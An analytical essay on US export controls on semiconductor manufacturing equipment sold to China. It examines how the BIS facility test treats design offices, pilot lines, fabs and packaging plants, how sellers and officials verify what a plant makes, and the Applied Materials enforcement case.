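According to the two right-hand entries for listed machines, a US company may keep an advanced machine running in a mature fab but may not send another one there without a license. This distinction makes some sense if BIS was worried about where new machines might end up, because repairs don't add to the country's stock of machines. But repairs do keep a machine usable, and it could later be moved to another fab.

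BIS also exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or a closely allied country, unless an organisation based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country owns a majority of the company. It wanted to make compliance easier and to remove a reason for these companies to avoid hiring Americans. An American engineer employed by a Japanese toolmaker could now service its machines in an advanced Chinese fab without a licence under this control, but would need one when working for a Chinese toolmaker. A freelancer has to apply the test to each client separately.

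The exemption covers only individuals. A US company is also a US person, and BIS told commenters that all of such a company's activities need review under the control. A Japanese toolmaker could therefore send an American engineer to a fab where an American toolmaker could not send anyone without a licence. BIS seems to have accepted this because it expected allied governments to impose controls on their own companies, and it referred to controls that those governments "maintain or may establish".

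BIS also refined its earlier exemption for clerical work. It defined facilitating a shipment as making it easier by helping to bring it about. It said that administrative staff who only carry out someone else's decision may even refer a business opportunity to a non-American. But a manager who decides whether to ship would need a licence if the shipment needed one.

The licensing policy for US persons is harder to interpret. BIS presumes denial, but it presumes approval for activities involving a foreign-made item that is not subject to the EAR and does the same job as one that is. Paragraph (c)(2) applies only to items not subject to the EAR, so the exception, read literally, could cover almost any foreign machine with an American equivalent, which is most of the market. BIS did not explain how broadly it meant the exception to apply.

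### The public comments

BIS invited comments on the implications of the new wording, but the wording took effect before the comment period ended. The original deadline was 18 December 2023. The National Foreign Trade Council's *Request for extension of public comment period* (2023) asked for another month, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) moved the deadline to 17 January 2024. At the end of January, the rule's docket (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) listed 23 comments, compared with the 43 that BIS had answered on the 2022 rule.

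The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Semiconductor Manufacturing IFR* (2024) does not discuss the change from "fabricates" to "production" in its 16 pages. The association's members account for more than 99 per cent of the US chip industry by revenue, so one might have expected an objection if the new wording had alarmed them. The association instead objected to the controls on end uses and US persons as a whole, which it thought were "arguably unnecessary" now that BIS had put the most advanced equipment on its control list.

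That argument is weak for the tools that matter most to the factory clause. An advanced fab also needs ordinary etching and deposition machines, which are not on the list of advanced equipment. If BIS relied on the list alone, US companies could supply all the unlisted equipment on the production line.

The association's argument about foreign competitors was stronger. Japan and the Netherlands had agreed with Washington on a list of equipment to control, but neither had an equivalent of the factory clause. Toolmakers there, and in South Korea, Taiwan and Israel, could still sell unlisted machines to advanced Chinese fabs and service them. Where these companies make a good substitute, requiring a US licence for one more building only changes who supplies the machine. The 2023 wording increased the number of buildings that US companies had to treat as restricted, but did not address sales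 by their foreign competitors.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried to ease the problem by presuming approval of applications where a foreign product outside US control would do the same job. The Semiconductor Industry Association replied that its members would still have to apply and wait, sometimes for years, while foreign sellers could ship at once, and complained of having to prepare thousands of applications. In 2022 BIS had expected five extra applications a year from the US-person control on chip factories and 25 from the new chipmaking end-use controls. The gap is so wide that the two sides may have been counting different things, but it suggests that BIS underestimated the work.

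The association also argued that restrictions on servicing were driving Chinese makers of older chips to replace American machines with domestic ones. It cited an analysis in which local manufacturers won 47 per cent of Chinese foundries' machinery tenders between January and August 2023. That figure predates the new wording, and the 2023 rule still let US companies service plants known to make only mature chips. If the restrictions caused the shift, it was probably partly because plant managers were choosing machines that would run for many years and feared what Washington would do next.

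Only one small request in the association's comments directly concerned control by site. The association asked BIS to confirm that moving a machine elsewhere in China for repair or storage does not change its end use. This question matters in practice when a licence depends on where the machine will be used, but it hardly arises under a control based on what the machine is.

BIS issued corrections and clarifications in April 2024. In *SIA Comments on Corrections and Clarifications IFR* (2024), the Semiconductor Industry Association resubmitted some comments on the earlier rules that it said BIS had not yet addressed.

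## Which sites count: design offices, pilot lines, fabs and packaging plants

A US supplier now has to ask whether "production" of advanced-node chips occurs in the building where its goods will end up. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "production" and "development" in § 772.1 of the EAR. The same definitions apply to lasers, marine equipment and machine tools, so they match the steps of chipmaking only roughly.

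### The two definitions

"Development" relates to "all stages prior to serial production". BIS gives these examples:

- design work, including research, analyses, concepts, data, layouts, and configuration and integration design
- assembling and testing prototypes
- "pilot production schemes"
- the "process of transforming design data into a product"

"Production" means "all production stages". Here the examples are product engineering, manufacture, integration, assembly, inspection, testing and quality assurance.

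The line between the two terms depends on "serial production", which § 772.1 does not define. Engineers normally use the phrase for making a settled design repeatedly rather than making trial pieces. Neither term's definition sets a minimum quantity.

The table applies the definitions to an advanced-node chip. Each row assumes that nothing else happens in the building.

| Step | EAR term | Does the building count? |
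|---|---|---|
| Circuit design and layout | Development | No |
| Working out the process recipe on trial wafers | Development | No |
| Pilot runs before serial production | Development | No, but the boundary is unclear |
| Late-stage product engineering | Production | Yes |
| Wafer fabrication, including checks on the process | Production | Yes |
| Cutting, packaging and final testing | Production, but BIS excludes steps that leave the chip's technology level unchanged | Usually no |

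Blank-wafer producers and mask makers are not in the table. BIS told a commenter that making basic silicon wafers falls outside § 744.23, the section that contains the factory clause. BIS treats a mask as equipment, which suggests that a shop making only masks does not produce chips. However, it did not rule on shops that make masks for advanced chips. A US-made mask needs a licence if it is going to a building where advanced-node production occurs.

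### Why development alone does not count

Development sites fall outside the factory clause without a separate exemption, because the clause applies only to buildings where production occurs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed this reading when it issued the October 2023 rule. BIS was worried that the controls would otherwise cover companies that design consumer chips, such as smartphone processors, for manufacture outside China or at approved facilities in China.

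This worry makes sense because the clause covers so many kinds of goods. If design offices counted, a US company would need a licence to sell ordinary workstations to a Chinese firm designing a 5 nm phone processor, even if a foundry in Taiwan would make the chip.

BIS's reason for excluding development-only sites fits a research fab less well than a design office. A design office has no machines that could make a chip, whereas a research fab working on a 5 nm process may have a full set, and its engineers can take the finished process to a volume plant. BIS could have applied the facility test to any site that processes wafers for advanced chips, which would have covered research fabs but not design offices. As written, the test covers neither if they do only development, although the Entity List, controls on particular items and BIS letters to suppliers can still apply to them.

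Development is no longer exempt from the licence requirement when it shares a building with advanced-node production, whatever kind of chip is being developed. An engineer designing a 40 nm controller for washing machines can receive a new US-made workstation without a licence if she works in a separate office, but not if her desk is upstairs from a 14 nm production line.

This strictness makes sense for an etching machine, which engineers could also use for production, but is harder to justify for a workstation. A company could avoid the restriction by moving its designers to another building, without changing which chips it can produce.

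### Product engineering and packaging

Late-stage product engineers work on a chip before volume fabrication, or while the fab is still struggling with it, whereas workers at the back end of chipmaking receive wafers whose circuits are already complete. The two are easy to confuse because both sound like the end of the process.

Both kinds of work fall within the EAR definition of production, but § 744.23(a)(5) excludes only back-end steps that do not alter the chip's technology level. Before that, someone had asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether a fabrication facility meant the plant "where the technology node is created" or the packaging company at the end, and BIS answered in guidance that it meant the former.

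The factory clause uses "production" twice, once for what happens in the building and once for what the customer will do with the item, and the exclusion narrows both uses. A plant that only packages 7 nm chips is not a production site, so its suppliers need no licence under the clause. A machine for testing finished chips also needs no licence under the clause, even when it goes into a fab that makes 7 nm wafers, because the customer will not use it for "production" as the clause uses the word.

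The exclusion does not change the meaning of "development", which includes assembling and testing prototypes. Read literally, the clause therefore requires a licence for a tester that will check prototypes inside an advanced fab, but not for an identical tester that will check chips for shipment. BIS probably did not intend this result, but its reply to one commenter protects only equipment used "exclusively in back-end production stages", so a supplier who knows about the prototypes would be wise to ask BIS first.

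### What the makers of test equipment wanted

The test-equipment company that objected to a control based on location asked BIS to exempt items used exclusively in back-end work, and named particular categories on the control list. A list of exempt categories would have let sellers check a machine's category without considering where it would be used. BIS accepted the objection but based its exclusion on the manufacturing step, so a seller still needs to know what the customer will do with the tester.

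Another commenter argued that the clause should not cover its automated test equipment at all. It said the equipment was for "use" rather than production, because it only checks chips after they are made. "Use" is an EAR term covering operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS disagreed because its definition of production expressly includes testing, but said that the back-end exclusion should solve the company's problem.

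The two routes probably had the same result for that company, but they would have had different results for the rest of the industry. If testing had counted as "use", makers of the inspection machines that fabs rely on during wafer processing could have made the same argument, and those machines are very important to advanced production. In a short FAQ on the meaning of "production", the Bureau of Industry and Security includes equipment needed for any production stage, including testing. It tells companies to assess what their equipment does and declines to provide a list.

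A third commenter proposed the distinction that BIS adopted, between equipment that checks the fab's process and equipment that screens finished devices. The commenter thought the process equipment warranted control. Under BIS's reply, the clause covers a microscope that measures circuit lines after etching, but not a machine that only runs packaged processors and rejects the faulty ones.

Wafer probing is harder to classify. A probe tests each die electrically after fabrication but before the wafer is cut. BIS comes closest to drawing a boundary in a note to another paragraph of § 744.23, which describes the front end as running from a blank wafer to a completed one. By that standard, probing a completed wafer belongs to the back end. But process engineers also use probe results to find faults in earlier steps, and a probe bought partly for that purpose is not exclusively back-end equipment.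 Companies can ask BIS for an advisory opinion in such cases.

### Pilot lines

BIS classifies "pilot production schemes" as development, so a building that runs only pilot lots of an advanced chip should fall outside the facility test. But BIS said it chose the word "production" partly to cover early manufacturing steps and research fabs. An engineer could describe the same box of 25 wafers as a pilot lot or as early manufacturing.

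The number of wafers can't settle the question, and a paying customer doesn't settle it either, since foundries also make prototypes for customers. The most useful guide is probably the phrase "prior to serial production", which makes the order of events important. It suggests the following answers for four kinds of lot:

- **Recipe trials.** Engineers change the process from one lot to the next and scrap the wafers afterwards. This is development.
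- **Yield trials before launch.** The recipe is nearly final, and engineers want to know how many chips will work before a volume fab takes over. This is also development, and is what most people would call a pilot run.
- **Troubleshooting after launch.** Another fab already makes the chip in volume, and the research fab runs more lots to find out why some copies fail. Serial production has begun, so this work looks like product engineering, which counts as production.
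- **Small-scale supply.** The research fab repeatedly makes a finished design for a customer because no volume fab is ready. This is probably serial production on a small scale.

This reading assumes that serial production anywhere ends the development stage for that chip. A company could reply that serial production has never taken place in its research building, even if it has in another building. BIS has not settled the point, but it wants to cover late-stage product engineering at sites away from the volume fab, which favours the reading used here.

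The test can restrict a fab that does little production work while leaving out a research institute that may contribute more to China's next generation of chips. If a research fab spends nearly all its time on future processes but regularly troubleshoots a 14 nm product for a sister plant, the whole building counts, and suppliers need licences for its research equipment too. An institute that never takes part in production stays outside the test, even if it is developing a more advanced process.

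### Stacked memory

When BIS wrote the back-end exclusion in October 2023, packaging could hardly affect whether a chip counted as advanced. That changed for DRAM when BIS switched its test from half-pitch to density. BIS applies the current limit, 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, to a single die, a stack or a package. For a stack, it divides the total capacity by the area the stack occupies. If the stack is inside a package, it uses the package's area instead.

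A hypothetical memory die holds 8 gigabits and measures 60 square millimetres. Its cells are too large to meet the separate cell-area criterion, and it has no through-silicon vias.

| Product | Calculation | Density (gigabits per mm²) | Above 0.20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One die | 8 ÷ 60 | 0.13 | No |
| Two dies, stacked | 16 ÷ 60 | 0.27 | Yes |
| The same stack in a 100 mm² package | 16 ÷ 100 | 0.16 | No |
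| Four dies, stacked in the same package | 32 ÷ 100 | 0.32 | Yes |

A packaging plant that puts four of these dies into one package turns mature chips into a product that meets the advanced-node definition. On the most natural reading, this changes the technology level, so the back-end exclusion does not apply and the plant becomes a production site. The same reading might cover plants that stack ordinary memory for phones, which may be more than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended. When it set the present limits, BIS (2025) was mainly concerned with high-bandwidth memory and other advanced uses of DRAM.

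A plant that stacks more modern dies may have a better claim to the exclusion, because if each die already exceeds the density limit when it arrives, stacking does not change its legal category. BIS could argue that "technology level" means more than being above or below a threshold, but it has not defined the phrase.

Some cases are easier to decide because a DRAM die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias is advanced whatever its density. A packaging plant that etches that many vias into a mature die makes it an advanced one, but if the memory maker etched them in its own fab, the die was already advanced when it reached the packaging plant.

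Logic chips have no comparable problem because packaging cannot change the node. A plant can combine several 7 nm dies with fast memory to make an AI processor much more powerful than any one of the dies, but the dies are still 7 nm. The facility test depends on how the circuits were made, so the performance of the finished package doesn't matter.

### Wafers from different buildings

Some manufacturers build parts of a chip on separate wafers and then bond the wafers together. Suppose a company makes a NAND chip this way in three buildings. Building A forms a memory array with 160 layers. Building B makes the control circuits with ordinary 65 nm technology, and Building C bonds the two wafers.

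Building C has the weakest claim to the back-end exclusion because bonding happens before the wafers are cut, when the chip still lacks either its memory or its controls. Building A should also count because it makes the 160 layers that make the chip advanced. Production includes every stage of making the chip, so Building A's owner would be unlikely to succeed in arguing that an array without control circuits is not yet an integrated circuit.

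It is unclear whether Building B counts. One stage in producing an advanced-node chip takes place there, which seems to satisfy the clause. But every circuit made there is mature, and a broad reading might turn any supplier of an input for an advanced chip into a production site. BIS rejected that result for basic silicon wafers, but control circuits are closer to a finished chip than a blank wafer is, and BIS has not specifically addressed them.

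In a harder variant, two buildings each make a 70-layer array and a third bonds the arrays into a 140-layer chip. Neither array reaches the 128-layer limit alone. The definition includes a note on measuring the density of stacked DRAM, but none on counting NAND layers across bonded wafers. If the layers are counted together, the bonding building certainly counts, and whether the other two do depends on the same argument as for Building B. Physical links between such buildings raise separate evasion problems.

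### Development of chipmaking tools

BIS took a stricter approach to companies that develop chipmaking machines. Under the October 2023 version of § 744.23(a)(4), which covers front-end chipmaking equipment, development alone triggers the licence requirement for listed items, whether the new machine will make advanced or mature chips.

A Chinese company designing an etching machine can therefore obtain US components on the control list only under licence, even if it has never made a wafer. The factory clause does not require a licence when a Chinese company designing a 5 nm processor buys the same components for development work, provided no production occurs in its building.

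BIS explained that Chinese-made equipment would weaken the factory clause. If Chinese companies could make their own etching and deposition machines, US licences for these tools would matter much less. BIS refused to exempt the development of tools for older chips because many front-end machines can be used to make several generations of chips.

One commenter said it seemed inconsistent that a US company could often ship a complete general-purpose machine to a mature Chinese fab without a licence, but needed one to ship parts to a Chinese company building a similar machine. BIS saw no conflict, since it aimed to prevent China from learning to make the machines. The difference does follow from that aim, but it also gives Chinese fabs a reason to keep buying from abroad while their domestic suppliers struggle to get parts.

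The original 2022 provision also hurt US suppliers. A company that exported parts and technology for crystal pullers, which grow the silicon ingots used for wafers, told BIS that it had put all exports on hold because of the provision and advised its engineers to stop work. In 2023, BIS limited the provision to equipment for front-end production, which starts from a blank wafer. Crystal pullers are used before that stage, so they now seem to fall outside the provision. BIS also removed unlisted goods, such as ordinary screws and tubing, from its scope.

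Equipment development can also happen inside a chip fab. Before a toolmaker sells a new machine, it has to qualify the machine by showing that it works reliably. BIS treats final qualification as part of development or production. If a 28 nm fab lends space to a Chinese toolmaker for this work, listed US goods for the qualification need a licence under § 744.23(a)(4), even though the fab makes only mature chips.

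### One campus, five buildings

Suppose a Chinese-owned chipmaker that is not on any US list has five buildings on one campus. A US company wants to supply each building with goods whose technical features do not trigger a licence requirement. The US company knows what happens in each building and that the goods will stay there.

| Building | Activity | Licence under the factory clause? | Reason |
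|---|---|---|---|
| Design office | Engineers lay out 14 nm processors | No | Layout is development, and the building has no production |
| Pilot line | Engineers run trial lots for a 7 nm process that has not reached serial production | No | A pilot production scheme is development |
| Mixed fab | The company makes 14 nm and 28 nm chips in volume | Yes, for goods used to develop or make chips on either line | Advanced-node production occurs in the building |
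| 28 nm fab | The company makes planar 28 nm logic chips | No | These chips are mature |
| Packaging plant | Workers cut, package and test the 14 nm chips | No | These back-end steps do not change the node |

Four of the five buildings contribute to the company's advanced chips, but the clause restricts supplies to only one of them, the mixed fab. That focus is sensible because every 14 nm processor has to be fabricated, and the mixed fab has the machines to do it. The clause's main weakness is that it doesn't cover the pilot line, which has similar machines and is preparing a more advanced process.

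Small changes would alter these results. The pilot line would probably become a production site if it started making a finished 7 nm product for regular sale. If the company moved the designers to a spare floor of the mixed fab, their new workstations would need licences. A tester used there only to screen finished chips would still not need a licence.

### Chips from firms without factories

The facility test does not cover a company that only designs chips, but a foundry still has to make those chips and ship them. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a foundry due-diligence rule for those shipments. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, BIS presumes that it is a restricted AI chip for data centres. The exporter can overcome the presumption if the designer is "approved" or "authorized".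 BIS initially approved 33 companies, while authorized designers are firms based in Taiwan and certain partner countries, without Chinese parents, whose foundries report on them to BIS. Otherwise, a foundry that packages the chip itself outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, or one of 24 approved packaging companies, can attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. (For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.) BIS gave packagers this role because a customer could order a modest-looking die from a foundry and have another company package it into a much more powerful product. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where these AI chips need a licence, to give Washington more oversight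 of companies from certain countries that use advanced foundries elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law-firm summary, explains that the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where they are located or where their ultimate parent has its headquarters.

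## How sellers and officials establish what happens inside a building

A seller can apply the facility test only if it knows which chips are made in a building, and the customer's employees know this best. US companies have to piece the answer together from outside. Officials have some ways to check, but they visit very few of the buildings.

### Checking one order

Suppose a Chinese chipmaker orders an ordinary deposition machine from a US toolmaker. The machine belongs to category 3B991 on the control list, and the buyer says it will go into a building that makes only 28 nm logic chips. If that is true and no other restriction applies, the toolmaker can ship without a licence.

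The quickest check is whether the buyer is on the Entity List. A toolmaker needs a licence to supply a listed company whatever the building makes, and now has little chance of getting one. According to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security granted only 16 new licences for listed companies in the last three quarters of 2025, for unusual situations such as winding down operations in sanctioned countries.

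If the name raises no problem, the toolmaker has to find out what happens inside the building. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suggested four kinds of evidence in its October 2022 guidance, starting with public information. A chipmaker's website often lists its fabs and their technology, but the list may be out of date or leave out work in progress. Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported in April 2026 that Huali Microelectronics, a Shanghai foundry, listed 28/22 nm on its website as the technology of its Fab 6. Reuters had reported a month earlier that research on 7 nm chips had been under way at the same site since 2025.

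A tool's capability is useful mainly for detecting false claims about what a buyer will produce. If a buyer who claims to make 28 nm chips asks for features that matter only at advanced nodes, the claim looks doubtful. An order for an ordinary machine is consistent with either 28 nm or more advanced production. A toolmaker that sells several kinds of equipment may learn more from the whole order, because double patterning adds etching and deposition steps, so a fab that relies on it tends to need more of those machines than a 28 nm line would.

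Proprietary market data could include subscription databases of fabs and the toolmaker's own sales and service records. A large supplier that has equipped the building for years may know it well, while a small firm making its first sale there may know only the address.

The toolmaker can also ask the buyer for an end-use statement. A useful one would identify the building and the chips made there, and include the buyer's promise not to move the machine. BIS does not treat such a statement as proof, but the seller can compare its specific claims with the other evidence.

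BIS also refers companies to its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which explains what to do about warning signs. In general, an exporter with no warning signs can accept what a customer tells it. If there is one, the exporter has to ask further questions and resolve the doubt before shipping. The guidance's examples include a customer who is reluctant to discuss the end use and one who declines routine installation or training. For a fab tool, refusing installation should worry the seller a good deal, because the toolmaker's engineers would see the room where the machine is going. (BIS added warning signs specific to chipmaking in December 2024.)

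A toolmaker still in doubt about a fab can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an advisory opinion or apply for a licence. One supplier complained that waiting for licences would take away its main advantage over foreign competitors, which was fast delivery. BIS replied that a company can apply before it has a purchase order, and that licences generally last four years, so later shipments need not wait. This helps much less with a new customer than with a regular one whose needs the seller can predict, because the applicant still has to know the particulars of the transaction.

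BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average. That average covers every kind of item and destination, so it is weak evidence of how long applications for fab tools bound for China take. *Chip Firm Projects Continued BIS Export Licensing Delays* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025) reports that Applied Materials told investors in August 2025 to expect lower sales in China, partly because it had so many applications pending.

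### When the seller cannot tell

The toolmaker may do all this and still not know whether the building makes advanced-node chips. Section 744.23(a)(2)(ii) then requires a licence, because the machine is on the control list and the toolmaker knows it will be used to make chips in China.

The toolmaker can ship the deposition machine without a licence only if it has good grounds for believing that the building makes nothing but mature chips; a lack of evidence that the building makes advanced ones isn't enough.

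A commenter asked BIS whether the rule created a duty to find out what happens inside a building. BIS confirmed that a company that cannot find out needs a licence. In effect, sellers may either investigate or apply for a licence, although BIS still forbids them from deliberately avoiding information.

BIS extended the same reasoning to distributors. Suppose a distributor sells 100 bottles of a listed photoresist to Chinese chipmakers. It knows that some of them make only mature chips, but it can't trace every bottle. BIS said that such a seller needs a licence for the whole quantity, unless it can identify the items that will not be used to make any chips in China or Macau. By the logic of the rule, it should also be able to exclude bottles it can trace to a mature fab. A general belief that most of its customers are mature fabs would not help.

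The rule gives the operator of a mature fab a reason to disclose information about its production. If the operator shows a supplier enough, the supplier can ship at once. Otherwise, the supplier has to apply for a licence as though the fab might be advanced. BIS intended this effect, and told commenters that Chinese companies that are "transparent with their capabilities" would be less affected by the control than those that are not.

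An advanced fab has no such incentive, because its supplier needs a licence whether the fab tells the truth or says nothing. It gains only by persuading the supplier that it is a mature fab. The rule therefore penalizes silence but does nothing to stop a convincing lie. It can also hurt a mature fab that has ordinary reasons for secrecy, since production records reveal a good deal about costs and customers, and toolmakers also serve the fab's competitors.

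A seller that cannot establish the technology level can apply for a licence, but this is an awkward remedy. BIS presumes denial for most Chinese customers, though it pointed out that a presumption of denial, unlike a policy of denial, leaves room to argue for approval. It considers the technology level, the customers and the compliance plan, among other factors, and the seller may have little evidence to offer on the first.

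### The suppliers' objections

The companies that commented on the 2022 rule mostly accepted that BIS had legitimate concerns about advanced fabs, but complained that they could not tell which fabs were advanced. One predicted that a company unable to classify a fab would either abandon the sale or apply for a licence and lose the customer while it waited, even if the fab turned out to be unrestricted.

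BIS shared the concern but expected the problem to fade. It had seen similar over-compliance after it expanded the military end-use rule in 2020, and said this had declined considerably once it published guidance. The comparison is only partly convincing, because guidance can correct a company that misunderstands a rule, but a seller may understand the facility test and still not know what a particular fab makes. BIS had also published a list of some military end users, but it declined to publish a list of advanced fabs.

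Suppliers of parts and materials had a harder problem than toolmakers. A commenter said that most companies shipping listed chipmaking items couldn't tell whether the items were going to a restricted fab, because several layers of buyers might separate them from the plant. BIS acknowledged that the rule might be a "compliance challenge" for some companies but kept it on national security grounds. The transparency argument is weaker here, because a fab can't easily reassure a supplier it has never dealt with. The supplier would have to get the information through each distributor, and distributors often prefer not to reveal their customers.

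Some companies had already stopped more than the rule required. BIS said it regretted this and encouraged them to ask about the scope of the controls. It also conceded that its first temporary licence had been too narrow to prevent other unintended disruption. Such disruption can weaken the control as well as hurt exporters. Refusing a sale to a genuinely mature fab out of caution does nothing to hold back advanced chips, and may send the customer to a supplier outside US control.

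### Letters about particular fabs

BIS can remove the seller's uncertainty by sending an "is informed" letter, as it did over SMIC in 2020. If the letter names a plant, the seller needs a licence to send certain goods there. The seller then only has to find out whether its goods are going to that plant, which is much easier than finding out what the plant makes.

In April 2026, the Commerce Department sent at least a handful of companies letters about two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Freifeld, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the recipients probably included Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA. One plant was Fab 6 of Huali, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business. The other, 8a, did not appear on the company's website, and Freifeld's sources believed it was still under construction. The letters covered tools and other materials and were also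 meant to stop shipments to Huali.

Fab 6 shows why officials might prefer a letter to the general rule. Reuters had reported that Huali was developing a 7 nm process there and planned an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. In April, a supplier could have argued that the building fell outside the facility test because it made mature chips and was only developing advanced ones. BIS could have answered that the supplier knew of the plan and that a machine delivered in spring would still be there when 7 nm production started. The letters made this argument unnecessary for the companies that received them. 8a had no existing production for a supplier to investigate.

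Letters are quick because they skip the rule-writing process, but for the same reason they apply only to the companies that receive them. A toolmaker that has not received one must still make its own assessment. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, welcomed the Hua Hong letters but told Reuters that they had to cover shipments from US toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries to have any effect. Hua Hong might also be able to buy replacements from foreign or Chinese companies. One of Freifeld's sources thought US suppliers could lose billions of dollars in sales, especially if they were equipping a new plant or one switching to more advanced chips.

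The 2022 letters on chipmaking tools later became part of a rule that applied to everyone. Freifeld notes that the Trump administration has used letters fairly often without always turning them into regulations. If the Hua Hong restrictions remain in letters, a US company that received one could face different requirements for the same building than a US company that did not.

### What officials can see after delivery

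A commenter on the 2022 rule doubted that the US government could control a machine once it reached China, because a foundry might resell part or all of a production line to a company making military products. BIS replied that such a transfer already needed authorization, and mentioned two ways it might learn of one. For certain licences, the exporter has to obtain a Chinese import certificate, which officials can compare with what they later find. Toolmakers also typically keep staff at the customer's site to help run the equipment.

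Import certificates don't help when a seller ships to a supposedly mature fab without a licence. On-site engineers could be a much better source, because they know which machines are running and may work out which chips the fab is making. What they learn can also count towards the company's knowledge when it considers the next shipment. But US companies need a licence to service equipment in an advanced Chinese-owned fab, so the controls limit this source where it would be most useful. Engineers who still work without a licence are in buildings that their employers already believe to be mature, and reporting a suspicion may lose the employer a customer.

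BIS can also make its own visit, called an end-use check. It makes some checks before licensing a shipment, to find out whether the recipient is genuine, and most after delivery, to see whether the goods are where they should be and being used as intended. Under an understanding reached in 2004, China's Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits in China and its officials accompany the BIS officers, so the Chinese government can delay or prevent a check.

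From October 2022, if a government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would begin putting the company on its Unverified List. After another 60 days, it could begin moving the company to the Entity List. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions for a company on the Unverified List, and must get a signed statement from it before sending goods that need no licence. Export Compliance Daily reported that in April 2025 BIS added 18 organisations in China and five other countries to the list because it had been unable to verify their legitimacy and reliability through checks.

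The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives the number of post-shipment checks that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong. The last column below shows total exports divided by that number.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment checks | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | about 18,600 |
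| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | about 10,300 |

These ratios make the coverage look worse than it is, because most exports need no inspection and BIS chooses shipments it considers risky. Even so, 174 checks a year is few for two places with so many factories, and the checks cover every controlled technology, from aerospace to quantum computing. The rise in 2023 followed the threat to list companies whose governments blocked visits. The end of China's pandemic restrictions probably helped too.

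Of the 642 checks in the table that BIS approved over the five years, the auditors found 99 still open. Of these, 23 had never taken place, and BIS staff had failed to close the other 76 on time. Half of those 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had not put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on an internal watch list. BIS's case-management system could not alert supervisors to overdue checks, so supervisors had to look through the records one by one. Managers learned of the backlog from the audit.

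The published audit does not identify the goods involved in the 23 missed checks, but gives their total value as about $1.75 million. No single item can have cost more than $664,000, so it is unlikely that BIS missed a check on a major new fab tool, though the goods could have included parts or used equipment. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but disputed their conclusion that it had not done enough to enforce the controls, arguing that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement work. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General replied that these checks are BIS's main way of verifying that exports have not been diverted.

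Even a completed check may not show whether a building meets the facility test. An officer can compare a machine's serial number with the shipping papers and confirm that it is in the right building. To find out whether another line in that building makes 14 nm chips, the officer would need access to the line, production records or finished wafers, and enough technical knowledge to interpret them. If the host restricts access, BIS may rate the check "unverified", which means only that BIS could not complete it.

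### The people available for the work

In March 2025, the technology policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cited reports that BIS had only two inspection officers for all of China (Axios, *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts*, 2025). Three months later, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that he wanted to increase its export control officers abroad from 12 to 30 (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). By July 2026, BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas, and Kessler (2026) was asking for 65. He also wanted to expand the enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 and raise its budget from $122 million to $301 million. He testified that enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle.

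A larger staff would allow more visits, but many of the requested posts are for other work. The fiscal 2027 request included 290 more enforcement agents and 38 specialised engineers, who would help with licence decisions and give technical testimony, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The engineers could matter more to the facility test than their number suggests, because someone has to judge a fab's node from its equipment and output. BIS had already grown from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, the audit agency of Congress, which also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan.

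BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal 2025, only 54 of them before shipment. For a fab tool that weighs several tonnes and will run for years, a check before shipment is more useful than one afterwards, because BIS can still refuse the licence. But if a seller concludes that it does not need a licence, it will not apply for one, and BIS will have no licensing decision for an early check to inform.

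### The Applied Materials case

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2026 order on Applied Materials is the most detailed public account of how a toolmaker handled a restricted Chinese customer. The case concerned ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. The company built the main modules at a plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and normally shipped them straight to customers. An outer enclosure and a unit for loading wafers came separately from Singapore.

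In spring 2020, the company's trade-compliance group began planning to move part of this work to South Korea because it expected that the US government might restrict sales to SMIC and other customers. It called the arrangement "dual-build". Workers in Gloucester would partly assemble the modules for a SMIC order and send them, with the remaining parts, to the company's Korean subsidiary. The subsidiary would finish assembling the modules, test them and ship them to SMIC. In practice, some modules were stored in Korea before shipment without any work being done on them there.

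Applied Materials made its last unlicensed shipment directly from Gloucester, Massachusetts, to SMIC on 21 September 2020. BIS's letter requiring a licence came four days later. The next day, a managing director told employees that they needed to "go into hyper drive" on Korea. The company applied for licences to ship from Massachusetts but was still waiting in January 2021, and a managing director warned that SMIC had "several of our competitors knocking on their door". The first machine went through Korea in March.

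BIS charged 56 violations:

- 54 completed shipments between March 2021 and June 2022, worth about $118.5 million
- an attempted shipment in November 2020, after the letter but before SMIC joined the Entity List, worth $3.9 million
- another attempted shipment in July 2022, also worth $3.9 million

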